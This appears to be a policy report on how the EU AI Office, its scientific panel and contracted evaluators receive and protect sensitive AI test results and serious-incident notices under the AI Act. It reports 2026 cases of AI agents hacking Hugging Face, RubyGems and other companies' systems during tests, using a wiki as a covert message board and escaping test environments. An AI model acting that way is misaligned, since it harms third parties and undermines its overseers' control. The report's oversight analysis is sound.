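Signing the Code changes how a company proves that it complies. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories keep their promises under the Code, whereas other companies have to make their own case, according to the law firm BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline*. Those other companies also have to send the AI Office a report on how they intend to comply. A company that signs the Code but opts out of one chapter can't use the Code to show that it meets the duties in that chapter,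 according to the European Commission.

A company that has not signed the Code of Practice has not promised to attach five samples from each test, send an unredacted report by the day of release, update it every six months or publish a summary. Article 55 still requires the company to test its model and document the adversarial testing. The AI Office can request the test transcripts under Article 91, but it must explain why it needs them, and the company can dispute the request.

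This arrangement would better limit who holds dangerous material, because the AI Office would receive only the transcripts it had decided it needed. But it would be worse for supervision, because officials can't easily ask about a test they have never heard of, and a company with a bad result has more opportunity to describe it vaguely. The AI Office would probably respond by sending non-signatories more requests, in which case it would still receive much of the same material, but later.

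### How the files travel

The Code lets a company give "access" to its Model Report through a link or a sufficiently secure channel specified by the AI Office. This wording would allow the company to keep the samples on its own computers and let officials read them there. But according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers must submit Model Reports, frameworks, incident reports and the compliance reports of non-signatories through EU SEND, a web platform the Commission also uses for other sensitive correspondence.

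The European Commission's *EU SEND*, a page for companies involved in competition cases, says the platform encrypts messages, checks that files were not altered in transit, requires two-factor authentication, and logs transmissions. Those companies use EU SEND to send merger filings and internal documents, which can be very valuable to a competitor.

The Commission has approved the platform for sensitive non-classified information, according to *Exchange of Information via EU Send* (2025), a notice from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. This is information that the Commission must protect by law or because of its sensitivity, but that has no security grade. The approval doesn't cover classified documents. If the AI Office or a government decided that a method for getting past a model's biological safeguards should be classified,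 it would have to be sent some other way, and the instructions to providers don't offer one.

The EDPS keeps messages on the platform for 12 weeks and some access logs for up to a year. Administrators can see who wrote to whom and the subject line, but not the message, so the EDPS advises users to keep sensitive information out of the subject line. These settings are for the EDPS's own correspondence, and the AI Office may have chosen others. Whatever the retention period, deleting a report from the platform does not delete copies that officials have downloaded.

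### What the Commission has not published

The Commission has not published how long it keeps a Model Report after downloading it, where it stores the file, which officials may open it, or whether it records who does. Nor has it published whether staff separate the biological test samples from the rest, so that someone reading about a model's cybersecurity does not also receive transcripts about viruses. Article 78 requires officials to delete data they no longer need, but the Commission has not explained when an old Model Report reaches that point. An official checking whether the company had fixed a weakness would want to keep a six-month-old report to compare with its replacement, even though the old one might otherwise seem obsolete.

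Internal rules may well cover all this, and there are good reasons not to publish some details, such as the location of a server. But an attacker would probably gain little from knowing the retention period, or that only named officials may open the transcripts. Both facts would help companies decide how to write up their biological tests.

The Code is far more specific about the companies' own security. Signatories must keep a register of every device that holds the weights of an unreleased model, encrypt the weights, limit who can access them, and run background checks on the employees who can. Weights are more valuable to a thief than a report, so the AI Office does not need to copy all of these measures. But it could easily keep a register of copies and a short list of permitted readers, which would work just as well for a file of transcripts.

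The size of the AI Office gives a rough idea of how many officials might read a report. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that 40 staff work on AI safety. The chairs who drafted the chapter wanted the AI Safety unit alone to grow to 100. The Commission has not disclosed whether everyone working on safety can open a Model Report, or only the few officials assigned to the company that submitted it.

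## The incident notices of 2026

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required developers of general-purpose AI to report serious incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The publicly known notices of 2026 concern AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) that used or attacked other organisations' computer systems. None is known to involve biology, but they are the best evidence so far of how the Commission would treat a notice that did.

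### The duty and its deadlines

The duty to report serious incidents is in Article 55(1)(c). Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the harms listed in the Act, such as a death or serious damage to property. Hacking fits this list badly, since an intruder can copy a company's files without seriously damaging any property. The Commission's guidelines therefore count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that the guidelines are not binding.

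The Act's only deadline is "without undue delay". The Code of Practice gives signatories fixed limits, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | First notice due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
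| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

A company therefore has five times as long to report a death as it has to report a major power failure. This may be because it takes longer to establish that a chatbot contributed to someone's death. Ten days is a long time if an infectious disease caused the death, but the company must still avoid undue delay, which should make it report sooner.

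While an incident is unresolved, the company must update its notice at least every four weeks. It must send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. A company that has not signed the Code has only the Act's general wording to follow.

### What a notice contains

The first notice gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, and the evidence of its involvement. It also covers the company's response and any recommendations the company makes to authorities.

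Later reports add an analysis of the cause, which must describe the model outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or that someone bypassed. The company must also include related patterns from its monitoring, such as near misses.

Suppose someone makes a toxin with a model's help and poisons another person. The analysis of the cause could contain the poisoner's questions, the model's answers, and the method used to get past the safeguards. These answers would have worked, while the random samples in a Model Report may be wrong or harmless. Signatories may redact a notice only as far as other EU law requires, so they could remove personal data but not a passage just because it is dangerous.

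The first notice need not contain any of this. An official who only needs to know that something happened and whether to warn anyone could work from that notice without reading the later analysis.

The Commission published a standard reporting form in November 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should make companies more willing to report borderline cases, although their reports could still lead to further questions.

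### The July incidents

Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack on its systems on 16 July. Five days later OpenAI revealed that agents built on its models were responsible, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). On 23 July Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, confirmed that the Commission had received a notification from OpenAI. He praised the company's cooperation but would not describe the exchange (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*).

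Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had hacked into three companies' systems during tests. The next day, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them "bilaterally" before the incidents became public, and would send more information. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quoted one official as saying the Commission might follow up more formally.

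If OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after Hugging Face's disclosure, informing the Commission before 21 July would have met the Code's five-day deadline. But the officials did not give a date for either company's first contact or make clear whether Anthropic had sent a formal notice or just called them. In November, a reporter asked Commissioner Virkkunen whether the companies had reported their incidents, and she said they had, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

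### The German wiki and RubyGems

On 7 September Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had sent an incident report about DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that OpenAI's agents had used as a message board. Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* reported that Reuters had made the case public a few days earlier. Regnier added that an incident report could not be a mere formality.

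He declined to say when the report had arrived, so nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether it was late. The researchers found that the agents used the site from 11 May to 2 July, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. OpenAI might have reported the incident in July, or only when it learned that the researchers were about to publish.

Eleven days later, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* said instead that OpenAI had not reported the wiki case. Regnier's statement is better evidence, because the other two outlets quote or paraphrase him. Euractiv may have meant that OpenAI reported the case only after others had exposed it.

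Euractiv's article was mainly about RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent security researchers had revealed that OpenAI's agents targeted it in May. A Commission spokesperson said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI said it could not confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws. It said they had used the registry for harmless tasks, which would mean there was no harm to report.

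Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading its duty to report narrowly and reporting only its most serious incidents. The report about misuse of a programmers' wiki is evidence against this, because such misuse is not obviously on the Act's list of harms. OpenAI may instead be reporting incidents that it has confirmed or that have already attracted attention.

In these cases the Commission would say whether it had received a formal report, but it did not disclose the contents or dates. That practice would be safe for most biological incidents if the company had already fixed the weakness. If it had not, an attacker would learn from the confirmation of a report about a named model that the model was worth trying, and might exploit the weakness before the company fixed it.

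### The requests for information

The Commission followed the notices with formal questions. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had found the documents the companies supplied voluntarily insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). In a speech in Dublin that day, Virkkunen described the requests without naming the recipients.

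These reports may well concern the August letters rather than a new round of questions. The topics Virkkunen listed in Dublin match those in the letters. She also described only two rounds of questions when she met reporters in Lisbon in November. The first went to the leading companies in August. The second went to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November and dealt specifically with the incidents, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* (2026).

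In the second round, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which took place in Europe, which models caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The replies could be more sensitive than any single notice, because each would bring a company's incidents together and describe what the company had to fix.

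Virkkunen said that the AI Office had received incident reports but lacked a complete picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and companies were sometimes unaware of what their own agents were doing. A duty to report doesn't help when the company hasn't noticed the incident. This would be a serious problem in biology too, since a user who gets useful help with a pathogen has a strong reason to make the conversation look ordinary.

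Some information reaches the AI Office outside notices and formal requests. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Virkkunen explained that some developers received no request in the first round because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. The AI Office may therefore hold a good deal of safety material that it never formally requested.

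On 9 November Virkkunen described investigations as a possible later step and said that enforcement always begins with requests for information, though several reports call all this an investigation. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* noted that the Commission had not found a breach of the Act or imposed a penalty. On 24 November Uuk still described the Commission as gathering information about incidents from the companies.

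More cases have come out since the summer. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta describe both cases but mention no notice to the AI Office about either.

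### Who else has received the notices

The Commission has confirmed only that the notices reached the AI Office. It has not said whether OpenAI or the Office sent the wiki report to any German authority, though a report about a German-language site would be an obvious one to share. It has also not said whether any national authority received the notices about the July incidents. When the Commission last commented publicly, the Office had no notice about RubyGems to pass on.

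According to Constantin, Virkkunen told members of the scientific panel about the follow-up on 9 October, describing the first requests and their topics. That does not show that the members have read a notice or a company's reply.

In November the AI Office also gave an overview of recent developments, including incidents, to the Advisory Forum, which advises on the Act. Uuk's summary does not mention any notices, and officials could have prepared such an overview from news reports. The Forum includes company representatives, so the AI Office has good reason to withhold confidential details from it.

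### Whether the Act covers tests before release

The July incidents happened while the companies were testing models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model from the Act until someone places that model on the market. According to Constantin, lawyers argue that this exclusion puts the incidents outside the Commission's authority. But a Commission official told Euronews, as Hardwareluxx reported, that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and this affects the EU market.

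The lawyers' reading is the more natural one for a model that nobody has released. Article 55 requires a model's provider to report, and a company becomes the provider by placing the model on the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for a deliberate trial of a system outside the laboratory, so it does not describe an escape.

Still, the Commission has arguments beyond its official's brief remark. The exclusion covers testing, but an attack on another company's servers is arguably no longer part of a test. Article 55 requires providers to address risks that stem from a model's development as well as its use. Providers must also notify the Commission when a model crosses the compute threshold, which may happen before release. These rules would be odd if the Act did not apply to models before release. The European Commission's *Commission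 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* also lists loss of control among the risks that providers must address, and the summer's cases show that it can happen during testing.

The Commission may not need these arguments for the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing two models together, and Arnold and Llerena describe only one of them as unreleased. If the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the EU market, the exclusion does not cover tests of it. Switching off the usual safeguards for the test hardly made GPT-5.6 Sol a different model, though OpenAI could argue that it did.

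Commentators also disagree about whether the attack did the kind of harm that the Act requires for a serious incident. Fischer and Presta argue that it may not have, because it caused no death, injury or serious damage to property. They cite Bastians and Herbosch's article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), although according to its subtitle the attack is reportable and future incidents may not be. The answer depends largely on how much weight a court would give to the Commission's guidelines, and no court has ruled.

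The companies reported the July incidents anyway, so the dispute mainly affects whether the Commission could fine a company that stayed silent. It could also affect confidentiality. Article 78 protects information people obtain while carrying out tasks under the Act, and someone could argue that a voluntary report about excluded testing falls outside those tasks. Commission officials would still owe professional secrecy under the EU treaties. An outside expert who saw the report might have no such duty apart from Article 78, so the Commission would be wise to have her sign a confidentiality agreement first.

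### Whether a biological test result is an incident

Suppose a company finds before release that its model can guide a trained biologist through a difficult step in enhancing a virus. The result is alarming, but it is probably not a serious incident, because the definition requires an incident or malfunction that leads to harm and nobody has been hurt. The model has not obviously malfunctioned either, since it answered the testers' question.

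The history of the text supports this reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal counted an incident as serious if it "might have led or might lead" to harm, but the final Act leaves those words out. The EU's Medical Device Regulation has similar words, so legislators knew how to cover a danger that had not yet hurt anyone. California's law also covers some such dangers. According to Fischer and Presta, it gives developers 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Even that rule might not cover a test result, because a capability that nobody is trying to misuse poses no imminent risk.

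Two points count against the narrow reading. The Commission's guidelines already extend the definition to cybersecurity breaches, and the Commission could extend it again to dangerous capabilities. But unlike test results, breaches have victims and their own reporting deadline in the Code. Virkkunen also told reporters in Lisbon that companies must always report any incident to the Commission. But she was talking about agents that had entered other companies' systems, and a remark to journalists can't widen the Act's scope.

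The narrow reading gives these results for biology:

| Event | Serious incident? | How the AI Office would probably learn of it |
|---|---|---|
| A test shows that a model gives dangerous help, and nobody is harmed | Probably not | Model Report, or a voluntary message |
| Police arrest a user before he can release a pathogen | Probably not | Updated Model Report, as a near miss |
| A thief steals transcripts of biological tests from the company | Perhaps, as a cybersecurity breach | Notice within 5 days, if the breach is serious |
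| A volunteer in a laboratory study falls seriously ill after following a model's instructions | Probably | Notice within 15 days |
| A user causes a fatal outbreak with a model's help | Yes | Notice within 10 days of learning that the model was involved |

The arrest is the most troubling case because it would provide evidence that someone had tried to use a model to cause mass harm, yet no deadline for an incident notice would apply. The Code expects a signatory to update its Model Report after a near miss, but a company that has not signed could wait for the AI Office to ask.

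A test result may also never reach the AI Office. If a company finds a model too dangerous to release, it never places the model on the market and so never owes a Model Report. Unless the result counts as a serious incident, the AI Office would hear about the most dangerous models only if companies chose to tell it. The July incidents suggest that some would, but others may prefer not to draw attention to a model they have shelved.

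Arnold and Llerena argue that the attack on Hugging Face shows the need for better information-sharing requirements. If legislators extended the duty to biological test results, they would have to be careful about what the notices contain. Under the present pattern, companies would eventually send the AI Office the questions, the answers and the failed safeguards, including for models that the public can't use. A better rule would require a company to report within days that a model had crossed a danger threshold, and let officials examine the transcripts later on the company's premises if necessary.

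## The scientific panel and the experts who test models

It takes specialist knowledge to judge whether a model's advice about a virus would work in a laboratory, and the AI Office can get that knowledge from outside experts. Members of the scientific panel advise the Office and may read what companies have sent it, while appointed evaluators test the models.

### Who sits on the panel

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), the "panel regulation", allows the scientific panel up to 60 members, and the Commission appointed 60. At least four-fifths must be nationals of an EU country or of Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA). Each of these countries may have up to three members and should have at least one if a suitable candidate applied.

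On the European Commission's published list, 49 of the 60 members are EU or EEA nationals, one more than the minimum. Every EU and EEA country except Liechtenstein has a member. The other 11 come from Australia, Canada, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine, the UK and the US. Bengio and Samwald, who led the drafting of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, are on the panel. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

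The Commission's list does not show how many members have expertise in biosecurity, but at least two do. Cassidy Nelson has led biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and Jassi Pannu is a doctor who has worked at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the US. Others may have relevant experience, but most of the familiar names on the list belong to computer scientists and AI policy specialists.

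The Act partly explains this. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 68*, every member must have expertise in AI, so even an experienced virologist would not qualify without it. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked applicants for expertise in at least one of eight areas. One of these areas included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as a single topic, and also covered discrimination and the manipulation of populations. The Commission reserved no places for biologists.

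### Whether members need a security clearance

Neither the call for applications nor the panel regulation requires a security clearance. According to the call's privacy notice, the AI Office would check applicants mainly for conflicts of interest, using publicly available information such as publications.

Applicants also filled in a declaration of interests, which covers jobs, advisory roles and research funding in the past five years, investments of more than €10,000, and the interests of spouses, parents and children. These are good questions for finding out whether someone is biased towards a company. A security check would also cover debts and criminal records, which someone could use to put pressure on an applicant.

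The Commission may consider "security concerns" when it chooses members for a task. It could therefore keep a member away from a biological file, but the regulation does not require it to check members' backgrounds before giving them such a file.

The panel's rules of procedure could add a vetting requirement. The Commission must publish those rules, but its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, does not mention them. They may be elsewhere on its website.

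A member can still need a security clearance later, because Article 13 of the panel regulation binds members to the Commission's security rules, including those for classified documents. EU clearance normally depends on vetting by the member state of which the person is a national, but Nelson is listed as Australian and Pannu as Canadian. If someone classified a biological finding, the panel might therefore lose the help of the people it most needed.

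### What members promise

Members sign a declaration promising to keep what they learn on the panel confidential, and Article 13 also binds them to professional secrecy under the EU treaties. The security rules they must follow cover both classified documents and sensitive non-classified information.

These rules on handling sensitive files partly fill the gap left by Article 78, whose storage and deletion duties bind only authorities. A member can follow the rules only if she knows that they cover a file, so the AI Office would need to mark a biological transcript as sensitive before sharing it.

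Panel members serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their responsibilities, so a professor can't pass a transcript to a doctoral student, even one who knows more about viruses.

A member whom the Commission dismisses for breaking these rules still knows what she read. The Commission appoints a replacement, normally from a reserve list of applicants who met the criteria but did not get a place.

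### How members get a company's documents

The panel cannot demand anything from a company directly, but it can ask the Commission to do so under the procedure in Articles 15 to 17 of the panel regulation.

Suppose a panel member is advising on how to test whether models can help someone enhance a virus, and she wants the transcripts from one company's tests. She can request them only if she is the rapporteur for the task. The Commission appoints the rapporteur and two contributors. At least a third of the panel's members must authorise her request, or 20 people when the panel is full.

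Her request must name her and the contributors and state what they need the documents for. She must show that she could not do the task without them and that she is not asking for more material, or more detail, than it requires. For example, she can't have the transcripts if the scores would be enough.

The AI Office then has two weeks to assess whether the request is necessary and proportionate. This period starts only when the request is complete, so the Office can gain time by asking for more information. If the Office agrees with the rapporteur, it may prepare a decision for the Commission, which requests the documents from the company. The Office regularly reports the panel's requests and its own decisions on them to the AI Board.

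Before reading the documents, the rapporteur must declare that she will use them only for the stated purpose and describe how she will keep them confidential. The AI Office can refuse access if her answers suggest a foreseeable risk to data security or confidentiality. Otherwise it gives her and the contributors access through "secure means" for a limited time, which it can extend if she gives a good reason.

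This is a careful procedure, and an ordinary official at the AI Office may face fewer obstacles to reading the same file. Still, it has some weak points for findings about pathogens:

- The AI Office must take account of trade secrets and confidential business information when it assesses the request. The articles do not mention public security at that stage. A transcript might contain no trade secrets and still be very dangerous.
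- Only the rapporteur has to describe her safeguards. The regulation's introductory text refers to "the requesting members", which includes the contributors, but the binding article does not. The contributors could be reading the same transcripts on badly protected computers.
- The regulation does not define "secure means" or forbid downloads. If the AI Office shows the files through a viewer on its own servers, access really does end when the time limit expires. If it sends copies, the time limit achieves very little.
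- To win the support of 20 members, the rapporteur has to tell them what she wants and why. If she explains that she suspects a particular model of being good at virology, people who will never see the documents learn which model to worry about.

The AI Office could fix most of this without changing the law, by asking the contributors for the same declaration and treating dangerous documents as ones that need stronger safeguards. The last problem is harder to avoid, although a rapporteur can usually describe her task without revealing what she expects to find.

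### Material that reaches the panel in other ways

The limit of three readers applies only to documents that the Commission requested because the panel asked for them. It does not apply to Model Reports, incident notices, or answers to questions that the AI Office sent on its own initiative.

The AI Office might want the panel's advice on any of these. Article 17 would not prevent it from asking ten members to read the biological part of a Model Report. The members would still have to keep the report confidential and follow the Commission's security rules, but the AI Office would decide how many of them saw it and for how long.

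The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026 show how this can happen. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel contributed questions to them, but does not mention a rapporteur or an authorisation by a third of the members. If members simply suggested questions and the AI Office sent them as its own, the limit of three readers does not cover the companies' replies. The members would have an obvious reason to read the replies, since they suggested the questions.

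At the meeting on 23 November, held in Brussels and online, the AI Office also updated the panel on its enforcement actions. The update may have contained nothing confidential, but an online meeting would be a bad place to discuss the details of a biological test. That could soon become a problem, because the members spent part of the afternoon planning their first work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

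One panel member also appears to advise the AI Office. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported that the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, as its Lead Scientific Adviser, and his name is also on the list of panel members. As an adviser, he might read files that Article 17 would keep from him as an ordinary panel member. This is not necessarily improper, but it makes it harder to tell how many panel members have seen a document.

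The panel's leaders also meet people outside the AI Office. Uuk reports that in November Ó hÉigeartaigh and Moës talked with the AI Board and the Advisory Forum about how the bodies could work together. A request from members of the Board or the Forum does not by itself allow the panel's leaders to share confidential information from the panel's work.

### Qualified alerts and the evidence behind them

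The panel can formally warn the AI Office about a model by issuing a qualified alert. To do so, it must have reason to suspect that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, test the model, or designate it as a model with systemic risk.

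Members can start work on an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel must vote for it. On a panel of 60, that means 31 votes, compared with 20 for a document request. The higher threshold is reasonable because an alert can damage a company more than a document request can.

The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, which also lets it correct or withdraw the alert later. The alert must identify a contact at the company and give the relevant facts and the reasons for the alert. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, and closes the alert if it decides not to. If it wants to demand documents, evaluate the model or require the company to take measures, it must first inform the AI Board. A rapporteur and two contributors then advise the Commission on what to do.

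The panel regulation does not specify what evidence members may see before they vote. Suppose a rapporteur and two contributors have read transcripts in which a model gives correct advice on enhancing a virus. They would need at least 28 other members to vote with them. Article 17 restricts access to "the requested information", which on a strict reading covers a detailed summary as well as the transcripts.

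The strict reading can't be entirely right, because it would have members vote on a serious accusation without knowing the reasons, which the alert has to include anyway. The rapporteur could instead give her colleagues the conclusion and perhaps the scores, and leave out the questions, the answers and any method for getting past the safeguards. Many of the computer scientists on the panel would lose less than it might seem, because they would have to rely on the biologists' judgement even if they saw the full transcripts.

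The rapporteur also has to consider the purpose she declared. If she obtained the transcripts to advise on test methods, she promised to use them only for that, and relying on them for an alert could break that promise. A careful rapporteur would say in her original request that she might also use them for an alert, since issuing alerts is one of the panel's tasks.

Evidence that does not come from a company is a harder case. A member testing a public chatbot in her own laboratory might discover that a simple trick makes it give detailed help with a pathogen. Article 17 doesn't apply, so she could send the trick and the chatbot's answers to the other 59 members to persuade them that an alert is needed. The regulation provides a secure interface for sending an alert to the AI Office, but not for discussing whether to send one, so a working method for getting past a model's safeguards could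 end up in dozens of university email accounts.

The way the panel votes could make this more likely. Its rules of procedure must cover voting by silence, in which a proposal passes unless members object before a deadline. Such a vote normally requires circulating the proposal in writing. For an alert about biology, it would be better to circulate a short version without technical details and send the evidence only to the AI Office.

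### What the panel must publish

Article 12 requires the panel to work transparently. The Commission must publish the members' names, CVs and declarations, as well as the rules of procedure and the panel's opinions and recommendations. It may withhold an opinion if publication would disclose confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union".

The exceptions do not mention public security. An opinion on how to test models for biological risk might include a good test question and its answer, which need not be anyone's trade secret. To withhold them, the Commission would have to argue that keeping them from attackers is a strategic interest of the EU. That argument is reasonable, though "strategic interest" sounds more like a term from trade policy or defence.

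The Commission also has better grounds for withholding such a passage. Article 78 protects public and national security interests, and an implementing regulation can't override the Act it implements. The call for applications also says the Commission may withhold documents under the exceptions in the EU's law on public access to documents, which include public security. Article 12 is therefore unlikely to force the Commission to publish instructions for making a pathogen.

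The panel can hold a hearing on a subject with companies, researchers and other interested people if at least three members want one. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, and Article 12 lists no exceptions. A hearing on how companies test for biological risk would be useful, but the panel shouldn't use one to discuss a particular model's weaknesses.

Article 12 does not mention qualified alerts. An alert is not obviously an opinion or a recommendation, so the Commission can probably keep it confidential, which is desirable if the alert concerns biology.

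Publishing the members' names lets journalists and companies check them for conflicts of interest, which matters because the panel can recommend action against some of the world's richest companies. But it also gives foreign intelligence services a list of 60 people, with biographies, who may have access to valuable information. The regulation does not require the Commission to reveal who works on a particular task, but if only a few members specialise in biosecurity, a spy could easily guess who would get a biological file.

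### What appointed evaluators can do

Articles 2 to 4 of the procedural regulation govern an evaluator's appointment and her access to the model.

The Commission must issue a decision specifying what access the company has to give, on what conditions and by when. Besides the weights, this can include the source code, the servers that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while someone is using it. The company may not impose technical limits that would seriously impede the evaluation. For a biological test, the company would probably have to supply a version that does not refuse dangerous questions, so the evaluator would not need a record of weaknesses in the safeguards.

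The European Commission says it may also require the company to switch off any logging that would record the evaluator's activity. This hides the test questions from the company, but it also removes an independent record of what the evaluator asked and what the model answered. If a dangerous answer later leaked, the company would have no logs to help trace it. It would be sensible for the Commission to keep its own log, but the regulation does not require one.

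### How the Commission chooses and removes evaluators

The Commission normally appoints evaluators after an open call, which it can also use to set up its standing list. It can appoint a member of the scientific panel without a call, but it must check that the appointment would not compromise the member's current work for the panel. If it would, someone else takes over that work.

Having a panel member test a model can help keep its weaknesses secret, although the arrangement may look too cosy. If the member has already read the company's biological results as a rapporteur, one person knows about the weaknesses instead of two.

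When the Commission assesses an evaluator's independence, it must check whether the evaluator shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any provider. It must also consider the evaluator's contracts with any provider in at least the 12 months before the evaluation. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an evaluator. A strict ban would exclude many experienced people, because organisations that test models for dangerous capabilities often do so for the companies that make them.

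The Commission must also take into account earlier evaluations the expert did for it, presumably because someone who depends on the Commission for work might tell it what it wants to hear. Rotating evaluators would reduce that risk, but each new evaluator is another person who learns how a model can help with a pathogen.

The information security rules for evaluators are stricter in one respect than those for the panel. Before appointing an evaluator, the Commission must assess whether they have security protocols or can use someone else's, and the evaluator must keep appropriate protocols in place throughout the appointment. The regulation also applies Article 78(2) to evaluators, so they must have adequate cybersecurity and delete data they no longer need, whereas panel members have no equally clear duty to delete data. But the regulation does not name a technical standard for evaluators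 or require them to hold a security clearance.

A company can send the Commission reasoned observations about an evaluator, but it has no veto. Its objections must concern the criteria in Article 92(2) of the Act, which are expertise, independence, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. The list does not include security. A company could argue that someone who leaves transcripts on an unprotected laptop isn't diligent, but it may not know that this has happened, since the regulation doesn't give it a right to information about the evaluator's security.

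The Commission may end an expert's appointment if new circumstances cast serious doubt on her independence, or if she fails to protect confidential information adequately. It may also end the appointment based on a company's observations, but only if they "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that she does not meet the criteria. This high bar makes it difficult for companies to delay an evaluation by challenging the expert.

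The conditions for the three procedures differ considerably:

| Procedure | Who must agree | Who may see the evidence | Security conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's request for documents | A third of the panel, the AI Office and the Commission | Rapporteur and two contributors, for a limited time | The rapporteur describes her safeguards, and the AI Office can refuse access |
| Qualified alert | A majority of the panel | Unclear for members who vote | A secure interface for sending the alert |
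| Appointed evaluation | The Commission | The evaluator, with no fixed limit on numbers | The Commission assesses security protocols before appointment, and the evaluator must delete data she no longer needs |

The lack of a limit on numbers matters because an evaluator can be an organisation, as the reference to shared ownership and personnel implies. If the Commission appoints a testing company, the regulation does not limit how many of the company's staff see the model's answers, so any limit would have to come from the contract or the company itself.

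### Who has the contract for biological tests

The Commission has already hired organisations to help it assess biological risk. The EU AI Act Newsletter described a €9.08 million tender with six lots, the first of which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won this lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it will give the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models.

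SecureBio (2026), a non-profit that works on biological threats, announced on 3 February that it would develop the biological tests. It named SaferAI, GovAI and Nemesys Insights among the other members of the group. SecureBio had earlier won a similar contract from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

These organisations will create sensitive material as well as read it, including threat models, which describe how an attacker might use AI to produce a weapon and where he would most need help. They may therefore hold dangerous documents before any company has sent the AI Office a transcript.

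It is unclear what security terms the contract sets. The tender notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, provides for new testing tools that are "private to the Commission". That should keep the test questions from the companies, but it does not specify where the contractors store their drafts, which employees can read them, or whether those employees have had background checks. A Commission contract would normally include a confidentiality clause, but it might not cover these points.

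It is also unclear how much of the procedural regulation applies to the group, because the Commission chose the group months before that regulation took effect. According to the Commission's notice, the contractors support the AI Office in monitoring companies, evaluating models and requiring companies to act. If the Commission formally appoints the group to evaluate a model under Article 92, it must assess the group's security, and the duty to delete data applies. Those rules don't apply when the group tests a model that any customer can buy or advises the AI Office on a Model Report. Only Article 78(1) and the contract would then protect the documents.

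Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, is also on the scientific panel. This does not break the independence rule, because panel members must be independent of companies that provide AI, not of the Commission's contractors. But he could hardly give the AI Office independent advice on his own organisation's tests, so the office would need to keep him off that work. The field is small, so the AI Office will probably face this problem again. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had also hired METR, which measures what AI models can do, to help spot signs that models might evade human oversight.

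### Whether outside experts are weak custodians

The obvious objection to these arrangements is that part-time academics without security clearance are the wrong people to protect dangerous information. Most panel members have full-time jobs at universities, where networks tend to be open and many people share offices and equipment. The Commission pays members only for work as rapporteurs or contributors on tasks that the AI Office requested, and otherwise covers only travel and similar expenses. A professor who lost her place on the panel would be embarrassed but would keep her university salary.

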